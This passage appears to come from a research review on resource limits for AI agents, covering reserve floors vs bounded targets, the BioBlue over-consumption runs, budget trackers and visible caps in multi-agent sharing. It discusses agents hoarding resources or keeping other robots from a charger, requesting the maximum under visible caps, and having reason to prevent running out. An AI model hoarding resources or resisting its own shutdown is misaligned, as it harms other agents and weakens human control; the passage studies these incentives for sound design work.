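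A reserve floor lacks this advantage because it sets no upper limit. A robot told to stay above 20% can sit on the charger at 100% while another robot runs out. A range of 20% to 80% would give it a reason to leave. But it would still have a reason to keep other robots away if controlling the charger raised its chance of staying within that range from 99% to 99.9%, so the designer would also have to specify how much certainty is enough.

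In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models keep to a bounded target. They gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten trials of 100 steps on each task. In one task, a level inside a simulated body drifted at random, and the model chose how much to consume to keep it near the target. Both models usually succeeded.

When there were two independent levels, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes started well and then failed badly. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then began to consume too much for one of them, which finished 227 units above target. In another, it consumed increasing amounts, up to 325 in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 units too high. The rewards penalised these excesses throughout.

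A drive to survive cannot explain this, because consuming more did not protect the agent. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may have encouraged maximising, although the reward was highest at the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other causes, including that the model imitated its own recent actions. They do not report an overall failure rate, and both models are small and old, so the runs show that this failure can happen but not how common it is now.

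The incentive argument can therefore be correct even if a model fails to follow the incentive. A one-line program would do better here, because it would consume exactly the shortfall, or nothing if there were none. This is a reason to handle numerical targets in ordinary code wherever a formula is available.

These runs involved one agent at a time, so they do not test whether a bounded target makes agents share. In the task closest to sharing, a stock of potatoes regrew faster when the agent left more of them unharvested. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many to get the best long-term yield but did not exhaust the stock. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvested fewer than it could have. Pihlakas and colleagues also describe Pihlakas's earlier set of eight test environments, which covers sharing between several agents.

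### Should the agent see its remaining budget?

An agent can plan to save a search for checking its answer only if it knows how many remain. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a tracker that shows the agent each tool's used and remaining budget before each step. The tracker is meant to let the agent adapt its plan without further training. Ye and Tan's coding agents also saw their remaining budget, but that test did not isolate the effect of showing it.

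How a model is told about its budget may matter too. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) sets up a comparison between telling a model how many searches remain and giving it only the price per search, the total budget and the number of searches so far. With a budget of $10,000, a price of $50 and 80 searches made, 120 remain. Ordinary code can calculate this reliably, so there is little reason to leave it to the model.

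The main evidence against showing limits comes from *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), in which agents requested shares of a common resource. The table shows in how many of 256 decisions per condition an agent requested exactly the maximum, counting only agents that needed less than 30 units.

| Goal | Hidden cap | Visible cap | Visible cap, plus a norm of requesting only what is needed |
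|---|---|---|---|
| Own interest | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 2 | 16 | 0 |

Some agents apparently treated the visible cap as an allowance. For GPT-4.1 Mini with the welfare goal, average efficiency was 0.96 with a hidden cap, 0.90 with a visible one and 0.93 with the added norm. With no cap it was 0.83, so even a visible cap was better than none. The effect was small, since agents went to the cap in at most 6% of decisions, and a cap on one request differs from a balance that runs down. Still, the result is a good reason to tell agents that they need not use everything available to them.

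Telling an agent how much energy it uses may not be enough to make it economical. Hansen and colleagues told their agents how much energy each token used, yet in the selfish version Qwen3.5-9B used 451 units per round, more than twice the reward for an easy question. Removing the round of discussion, which also used energy, saved more than giving the agent this information. It cut the agent's use to 223 units per round and kept it active for 15.6 rounds instead of 5.2.

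Showing an agent its remaining budget therefore seems worthwhile for tasks that need planning, provided that a program outside the agent enforces the limit and the agent cannot increase its own budget. The notice should also explain what happens at zero. If the program saves the work and a person or another agent can continue it, running out does little harm to the task, and the agent has less reason to prevent it. A notice that 12 searches remain before a handover gives the agent the same information for planning as a warning that it will die after 12 more searches. Researchers could compare the two wordings using the same model, task and budget.
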